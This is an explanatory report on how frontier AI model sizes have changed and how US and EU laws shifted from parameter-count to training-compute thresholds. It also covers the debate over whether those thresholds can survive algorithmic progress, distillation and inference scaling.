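Erdil gives several reasons for the decline besides growing demand and overtraining. Models had begun to write out long reasoning that users never see, which made speed more valuable. Developers were also spending more compute on generating synthetic text, which let them raise training compute without making the model larger. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, the companies still had larger models but were selling smaller ones trained on those models' outputs.

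Limited computing power also kept models smaller. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article in Transformer, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University describes a trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. The article reports that over the previous year, this trade-off had favored post-training and inference over pretraining. It cites xAI's Grok 4 as a cautionary example because the model trained on more data than any other at the time but did not seem markedly better than models the article describes as smaller, such as GPT-5.

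The return to growth is clearest among Chinese developers, because they publish their models' sizes. The largest disclosed total parameter count rose about fourfold in 19 months, from DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Chang reports that Xiaomi has also released a trillion-parameter model and that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models "are estimated to have trillions of parameters", but doesn't say who made the estimate. Li's revised test puts Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.1 trillion to 11.2 trillion. That is consistent with renewed growth, but the range is too wide to show how much larger Anthropic's models have become.

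The research firm Omdia reports in *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell links the slowdown to agents, which get some of their ability from software tools instead of a larger model.

The growth rate of the largest disclosed model size depends on the starting point. Between Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters in June 2021, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, the largest size grew about 10% a year. Since GPT-3, it has grown 16-fold. Omdia's low figure is therefore compatible with a fall in size after GPT-4 and a recovery since, because a trend drawn between two high points doesn't show the dip between them. Omdia also notes that the models people call "small" have grown from around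 100 million parameters to between 7 billion and 14 billion.

### Erdil's forecast

In December 2024, when leading models seemed to be shrinking, Erdil predicted that the trend would not continue. The switch to the Chinchilla rule could reduce model sizes only once, and demand was unlikely to jump again as fast as it had after GPT-4. Better chips would also make larger models affordable. Erdil expected a larger model to do better than a smaller one with the same generous inference budget, because the smaller one might lose track of a long text or miss complex patterns.

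Erdil put an 80% probability on most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, having more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody outside the companies can say whether he was right, because Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August without disclosing their sizes. For GPT-5, the corrected knowledge test gives 1.3 trillion parameters and Li's revised one gives about 2 trillion. GPT-4 supposedly has 1.8 trillion, and both estimates have ranges that extend well above and below that. Kimi K3 was the first recent Chinese model with a disclosed size above 1.8 trillion, and it came about a year after Erdil expected closed models to exceed that size.

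Erdil also gave a 60% probability that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release, which was slower than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If GPT-5 was about as large as GPT-4, tenfold growth would require leading models to reach roughly 18 trillion parameters by 2028. Kimi K3 is far below that, and so are the central estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Erdil expected slower growth because a model with 100 trillion parameters would be nearly as expensive as hiring a person for the same task, and guessed that most customers would get more for their money from a model with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

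## How laws moved from parameter counts to training compute

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used both parameter count and training compute. One clause defined a class of potentially dangerous models as having "at least tens of billions of parameters", and another required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also uses both measures but relies mainly on training compute. The main American and European rules since then have set no new parameter limits.

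| Text | Date | Figure | What the figure does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Tens of billions of parameters | Part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Triggered reporting to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Recital 98 | July 2024 | 1 billion parameters | Sign that a model is general-purpose | Guides interpretation |
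| EU AI Act, Article 51 | July 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Applies since August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | July 2025 | 10²³ FLOP | Sign that a model is general-purpose | Non-binding |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Defines a frontier model | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Defines a frontier model | Takes effect January 2027 |
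| US Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | None | Classified tests of hacking ability take its place | Criteria unpublished |

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from raw data such as unlabelled text), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

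A model had to meet every condition in the definition, so having enough parameters was necessary but not sufficient. A very large model with no dangerous abilities fell outside the definition, and so did a dangerous model with 5 billion parameters. The order did not specify whether "tens of billions" began at 10 or 20 billion, or whether to count the total or active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model.

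The reporting rule instead used training compute. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, over 300 times the training compute of GPT-3. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

The parameter clause would hardly have changed which language models companies had to report. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has about 900 billion parameters. Even at 2,000 tokens per parameter, it has about 90 billion. Almost any model above the compute threshold would therefore have had at least tens of billions of parameters.

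The clause had more effect on another part of the order, which directed the Commerce Department to study dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. Small open-weight models did not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, however capable they became.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

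### Parameters in the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The EU's member states and the European Parliament added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Under that chapter, all providers of general-purpose models must follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, must also test for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

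Parameter count is a factor at both levels but is not decisive at either. For the first level, Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Recital 98, quoted in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, models with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data should count as general. The recital gives no figure for the amount of data. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties of their own.

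For the second level, Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII. The annex lists the number of parameters first, followed by the quality or size of the dataset, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and numbers of business and other users, but the order implies no ranking. In its summary of the annex, the Commission mentioned capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools, but not parameters.

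Both parameter clauses came after DeepMind's Chinchilla result of March 2022. Biden signed his order 19 months after that result, and the AI Act reached its final form more than two years after it. Neither text gives a reason for its parameter figure. The AI Act does give a reason for using compute, in Recital 111, which describes cumulative training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the act entered into force.

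### Three models under the parameter clauses

GPT-3, Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash show how the clauses would apply to very different models. Alibaba has not published the training compute of Qwen3.5-4B, so the table gives an estimate that assumes the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, like the Qwen3 models.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | At least tens of billions? | At least 1 billion? |
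|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 4 billion | About 9 × 10²³ | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion total, 13 billion active | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes by total, doubtful by active | Yes |

The American order's parameter clause covers GPT-3 but not Qwen3.5-4B, which does far better on exam questions. The order's condition about dangerous abilities would probably have excluded GPT-3 anyway. But no other condition could have included Qwen3.5-4B if it had turned out to be dangerous, so the failure to cover small models was the more serious fault.

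Whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash meets the order's "tens of billions" clause depends on whether total or active parameters count. Its total is far above the threshold on any reading, but its 13 billion active parameters meet it only if 10 billion is enough. A lawyer would probably use the total, since the order refers to how many parameters a model "contains".

All three are above the European figure of 1 billion parameters, so it does not separate them. The figure was meant only to identify general-purpose models, but it can miss some of those too. Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million parameters, falls below it, although it took over 40% as much training compute as GPT-3.

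### From a billion parameters to 10²³ FLOP

The AI Act left companies to work out whether their models were general enough to fall under it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced the parameter figure in the Act's recital with one for training compute. Under the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

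The Commission prefers compute mainly because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in a single figure, which providers can estimate fairly easily. One threshold can then replace separate ones for size and data. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it will keep looking for other criteria that small companies could use. Heim and Koessler had made a broader case for compute a year earlier.

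To choose the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the Commission examined eight models with roughly a billion parameters, ranging from 600 million to 3.8 billion. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Six models were clearly above the threshold, one was almost exactly at it, and the one with the most parameters was below it.

The draft guidelines had proposed 10²² FLOP, as the law firm Freshfields reported. The Commission raised the figure because it decided that several of its first examples did not represent the models the act was meant to cover. Universities and non-profit groups had trained those models only for research.

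The 10²³ FLOP threshold reflects how much companies were overtraining small models in 2025. A model with a billion parameters has to train on about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, to reach it. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same model would take only 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a model could have up to about 29 billion parameters before crossing the threshold. A model that trained on little text can therefore meet the recital's parameter criterion but fall far below the guidelines' compute threshold.

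The compute figure is only an indication, and the act's definition takes priority. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, nor is one that only plays chess or predicts the weather. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

### What counts as training compute

The Commission asks providers to count compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating its parameters. To decide whether the model has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider counts nearly all the computation that contributed to its capabilities.

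| Included in the 10²⁵ total | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Testing that does not improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including text the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
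| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer discards |

Discarded text can add a lot to the compute a developer must count. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁵ threshold. The developer doesn't have to count any of that computation if the text is publicly accessible.

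A provider can estimate the total from the model's design, for example with the 6ND rule, or from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × average utilization

In one of the Commission's examples, training used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At half the chip's rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower the total by training with fewer bits per number.

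These details could decide the status of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just 3% below the EU threshold. If DeepSeek had used the same model to write a little over 3 trillion tokens of private training text, the total would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Post-training could also have taken it past the threshold. The gap is also much smaller than the 30% margin of error the Commission allows. A provider who mistakenly put all 1.6 trillion parameters into the 6ND formula would get 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above even the American thresholds.

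### Modifying someone else's model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it considers whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original model doesn't have systemic risk, the new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification. If it does, the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

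A company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The European Commission chose a test relative to the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of text takes more compute on a larger model. For a model of fixed size, a third of that compute covers roughly a third of the original training text, or about 5 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission's *General FAQ* therefore expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases.

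The one-third criterion can miss a large change in ability. Reinforcement learning turned V3 into R1-Zero and greatly improved its mathematics. During that training, the model generated about 5.3 million attempts at problems. Even at 10,000 tokens per attempt, generating the attempts and training on them would have taken only about half a percent of V3's training compute. An outside company that did the same would be far below one-third, though the Commission could still argue that the change was significant.

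### The EU threshold in 2026

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins. The exemptions from documentation duties for free and open-source models don't apply to open-weight models above the threshold.

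Crossing the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. To rebut it, the provider has to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission also advises providers to include other relevant details, such as the number of parameters, so parameter count still serves as supporting evidence. Safeguards against misuse are not enough to remove a model from the category.

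The comparison with the most advanced models becomes harder to meet as AI improves, but the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations stays the same until the Commission changes it. When the European Commission explained the rule in early 2025, it estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and it believed that only a handful of companies made such models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and national governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

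In a study for the European Commission's research centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the compute threshold and suggested that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Work on the criteria for systemic risk, which include parameter count, was given lower priority.

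The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

State law still used the 10²⁶ figure after Biden's order was revoked. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

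SB 53 uses both training compute and revenue to determine which rules apply to a developer. Every developer of a frontier model has to publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definitions need updating.

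New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a developer could not avoid the law just by selling a smaller student model. The EU, by contrast, lets a provider leave the teacher model's training compute out of the student's total.

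Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses cyber ability rather than a parameter or compute threshold to determine which AI models it covers. It tells officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". In principle, the order could cover a small model and exclude a very large one with weak hacking skills.

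Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets the definition. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme may leave gaps if large developers decline to take part or if officials define the covered models too narrowly.

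Officials finalized the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported an exemption that would make coverage depend on cost and openness as well as hacking ability. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework would cover as an unknown. Developers can use their own records to calculate whether they have crossed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but under the federal order they have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

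## Whether compute thresholds weaken for the same reasons

The best-known failure of parameter count is that it doesn't reflect how much data a model was trained on. A compute threshold avoids this problem because training compute rises when a developer adds data. It also works fairly well for mixture-of-experts models. But better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year, distillation lets a model benefit from compute counted in another model's total, and no compute threshold in force counts the computation a model does while answering users. Researchers disagree about whether thresholds are still useful despite these gaps.

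### More data and more experts

The 6ND rule multiplies parameters by tokens, so a small model trained on a lot of text gets a high total. Compute therefore correctly ranks Qwen3 8B above the much larger GPT-3. A developer also cannot use overtraining to get around a compute threshold, because overtraining reaches a given loss with fewer parameters but more training compute.

Heavy overtraining makes training compute overstate capability. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 56 trillion tokens takes 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth as much, though the formula is less reliable at such a high ratio of tokens to parameters. For a regulator, overstating capability is less worrying than understating it, because the threshold then covers a model that is weaker than its compute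 suggests.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) recommends that developers of mixture-of-experts models count the computation for every expert, not only the active ones. Counting operations mostly settles which to include, because the 6ND rule with active parameters already covers the computation each expert does on the tokens routed to it.

Sparse models still get more out of each operation. The EU's presumption of high-impact capabilities covers Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with nearly four times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but not DeepSeek-V3, which used a third of the threshold and did better on many tests. Better training text explains part of that result, and compute thresholds don't account for text quality either.

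### The same compute buys more each year

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. In 2025, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. A capability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁴ after about two years if the yearly factor is 3, or after about seven months if it is 60.

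The estimates vary so much partly because the rate depends on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers who kept pace with the leaders' compute saw efficiency gains of tens of thousands-fold, while smaller developers saw progress closer to the much slower improvement in hardware. Patel and Han's experiment is consistent with this pattern. At the small budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data and recipes together gave about a 44-fold gain, which is less than a doubling each year. The measured rate also depends on which older model researchers use for comparison.

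This affects how quickly a threshold becomes outdated. If most of the gains appear only in very large training runs, a small developer far below the threshold will catch up much more slowly than the headline rates suggest. A large developer training just under the threshold would still benefit, but regulators are likely to know about such a company already. The study also argues that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress.

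According to *The Closing Window*, a regulator who wants to keep dangerous models under control has to keep lowering the threshold, and developers can eventually train such models on small groups of chips that nobody monitors. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train one, compute would probably become useless as a basis for regulation.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because developers keep using more compute for training. In its newest count, Epoch AI estimates that 33 models took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and lists another 22 that may have. The latest entries date from mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. Only two of the 33, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP.

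The count is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and for several closed models it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders thus had to infer compute from capability, even though compute is used as a proxy for capability because it is supposed to be easier to observe. A regulator who can see a developer's records does not have to make this inference.

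*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. These projections assume that compute for AI grows about fourfold a year and that developers keep dividing it among large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI separately projects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Any one law would not cover all of these models. The EU's rules, for example, do not apply to a model that its developer offers only in China.

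The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon stop fitting that assumption, in a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, so the assumption still held in mid-2025.

A fixed threshold can therefore become both too strict and too lenient. It still covers GPT-4 and other 2023 models that are far behind the leaders, while newer, more efficient models stay below it.

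### Distillation and run-time reasoning

Distillation only partly escapes a compute threshold, because the EU's guidelines count the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, points out that the EU can also classify a model by benchmarks and other technical tools, regardless of its compute. That requires someone to notice the model and test it first.

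Inference compute escapes completely. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found no obligation in any of them that depends on inference. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why this could matter so much. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute:

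effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pretraining compute + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform like a model well above the American thresholds.

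Someone with one valuable or harmful goal could use ten thousand times the compute of an ordinary answer, though a company could not do this for every question from millions of users. A compute-optimal dense model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 90 billion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand times that is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would take one Nvidia H100 about half an hour at full rated speed and considerably longer in practice.

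Companies can also use inference compute during training, for example by having a reasoning model write text for the next model to learn from. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute could cover the new sources of capability without being stretched quite far. The European Commission's guidelines later included the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data in the 10²⁵ total, but they still leave out the compute a model uses to reason for its users.

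| Mechanism | Does training compute reflect it? | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | Yes | Overstates heavily overtrained models |
| Mixture-of-experts designs | Yes, through active parameters | Sparse models achieve more with the same compute |
| Better methods and data | No | Compute needed for a capability falls 3- to 60-fold a year, by recent estimates |
| Distillation | Partly | The student's total omits the teacher's training |
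| Inference compute | No | The total stays the same however long the model reasons |

### The dispute over thresholds

Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because capability is only loosely linked to risk. They still consider it the best first filter available, since regulators can know the figure before training. Because the measure is crude, they argue that crossing a compute threshold should trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The safeguards a developer must keep should then depend on the test results.

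The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although user numbers are a weak indicator of how harmful a platform is. When Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures for AI, they judged parameter count to have a low to medium correlation with risk, training compute a medium one, and capability tests a higher one.

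Testing can later clear a harmless model that a first filter flags, but nobody is obliged to test a dangerous model that it misses, so the gaps in training compute as a measure still matter. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually, and suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for better post-training. OpenAI announced o1 soon afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which would have used up the entire margin.

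Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, concludes that compute thresholds as currently implemented are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate ..." Hooker argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number. xTrimoPGLM used six times the compute of the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models, without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. Thresholds also treat two models with the same training compute the same way, even if only one has had safety training.

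Some of Hooker's evidence concerns parameters more than compute. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and the best score on a public leaderboard for models under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Small models can improve that much because developers train them with more compute. Training Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B is better evidence for Hooker's argument because it concerns compute directly.

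Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. The EU, for instance, lets providers rebut its presumption about models above the threshold. That answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but not the complaint that they miss capable models trained with less compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argues instead that the most advanced language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. This is still plausible for abilities that no model has yet shown. Thresholds offer less protection a year or two after an ability appears, when other developers can reproduce it with much less compute.

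The main weakness in Ord's argument, which Ord acknowledges, is that many ways of using more inference compute stop helping after a while, so a model given 100,000 times its usual amount may waste most of it. The 0.7 in the formula is only a rough average of earlier findings, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. By the formula, the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote with extended thinking should have the same effect as a 5- to 8-fold increase in pretraining compute, but Epoch AI attributed only about half of its estimated tenfold gain to longer thinking. The formula may therefore slightly overstate the benefit of extra inference compute, and nobody has shown that it holds for a 10,000-fold increase across most tasks.

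Even so, the trend supports Ord's view. In AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. Hacking is one of the abilities these laws are meant to address.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, want to repair thresholds rather than replace them. They identify four kinds of technique that could make a model more capable than its counted compute suggests: extensive fine-tuning, reusing existing models, enlarging an existing model, and spending more compute on inference. They recommend that regulators add an allowance for the compute these techniques save. Some of the gaps have since narrowed. The EU's guidelines and California's SB 53 both count fine-tuning, and the EU also counts the training of models whose weights the developer builds on. But Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current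 estimates of the savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them, so any fixed allowance would be hard to justify to a company just below the threshold.

### Proposed repairs

Counting inference compute, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend, would directly address the largest gap, but it is hard to decide what to count. A model's total inference compute would mostly measure its popularity, and a simple model with a hundred million users could exceed a highly capable one with a few thousand. Compute per task comes closer to measuring capability, but the user chooses that amount after the model's release. As Ord puts it, the law would then have to regulate dangerous uses of a model and not just dangerous models.

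A regulator would also have to watch how people use models, which raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that companies already had the basic technology for fifteen. None was adequate against a hostile state running its own models. Methods that depend on a cloud company are also much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own computers.

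Ord's alternative is to keep the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that have had post-training to use long reasoning well. This avoids monitoring users, because the developer knows before release whether a model has had this training. But the rules would cover many more models. Qwen3 8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so duties that lawmakers designed for a handful of leading companies would apply to a model that runs on a laptop. Leading developers now train most of their models to reason, so in practice the lower threshold would replace the higher one.

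A related idea is to limit post-training compute separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify compute thresholds. One of them would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³. The limit on post-training would probably not have stopped DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning took only about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP even on a generous estimate. (The model it started from, V3, would have exceeded the limit on training.)

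Ord's formula could be used in law to set a single threshold for training and inference combined. This would make the treatment of large models that answer quickly and smaller ones that reason for hours more consistent. But the result depends heavily on the exchange rate. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute, a rate of 0.5 gives an effective 10²⁶ FLOP and a rate of 1 gives 10²⁸. The true rate differs between tasks, so a model could be over the threshold for mathematics and under it for writing. Ord offers the formula as a way to estimate capability and warns against relying on it too much.

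The least ambitious repair is to revise the threshold regularly, which lawmakers have already accepted in principle. The European Commission describes its 10²⁵ threshold as "currently under review." Revision can correct for algorithmic progress without a new measure, but regulators must first decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler explain that lowering it would keep it tied to the same capability, while raising it would spare the growing number of small developers who can afford to cross it. A better understanding of the risks, or better defences against them, could also justify raising it. Heim and Koessler think regulators should reconsider the level at least every couple of months, far more often than California's annual review, but frequent changes would make it harder for developers to plan training runs.

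A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a law would cover if it applied to every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable number that hardly grows. Hooker proposes a similar rule for the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures, and compares it to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income.

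Moving thresholds keep a regulator's workload steady, but the level of capability they cover keeps rising. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. If methods also become 3 times as efficient each year, the capability needed to trigger the rules rises as much as it would if compute grew by a factor of 12 to 15 a year and methods stayed the same. A model dangerous enough to regulate one year could be exempt the next. A moving threshold therefore suits a law about the most advanced models, such as the EU's, better than one meant to stop a particular danger, such as help with making biological weapons. A percentile rule would also leave developers unsure before training whether their model will be covered.

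Lawmakers can instead attach duties to the developer, as California's SB 53 partly does with its revenue threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Revenue and spending appear in a company's accounts, and rules based on them spare universities and small firms. If revenue alone decided who was covered, a large company could not avoid the rules by selling a distilled model or by shifting compute from training to inference. SB 53 does not rely on revenue alone, because the developer must also have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

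A spending limit weakens over time much as a compute limit does. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, assuming an optimistic chip price, that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The compute a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so the same limit would allow twice as much compute two years later, on top of any gain from better methods. Revenue limits do not weaken in this way, but revenue does not measure what a model can do. A small company could build a dangerous model on top of someone else's open-weight model and earn almost nothing from it.

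## Pretraining loss and measured capability as replacements

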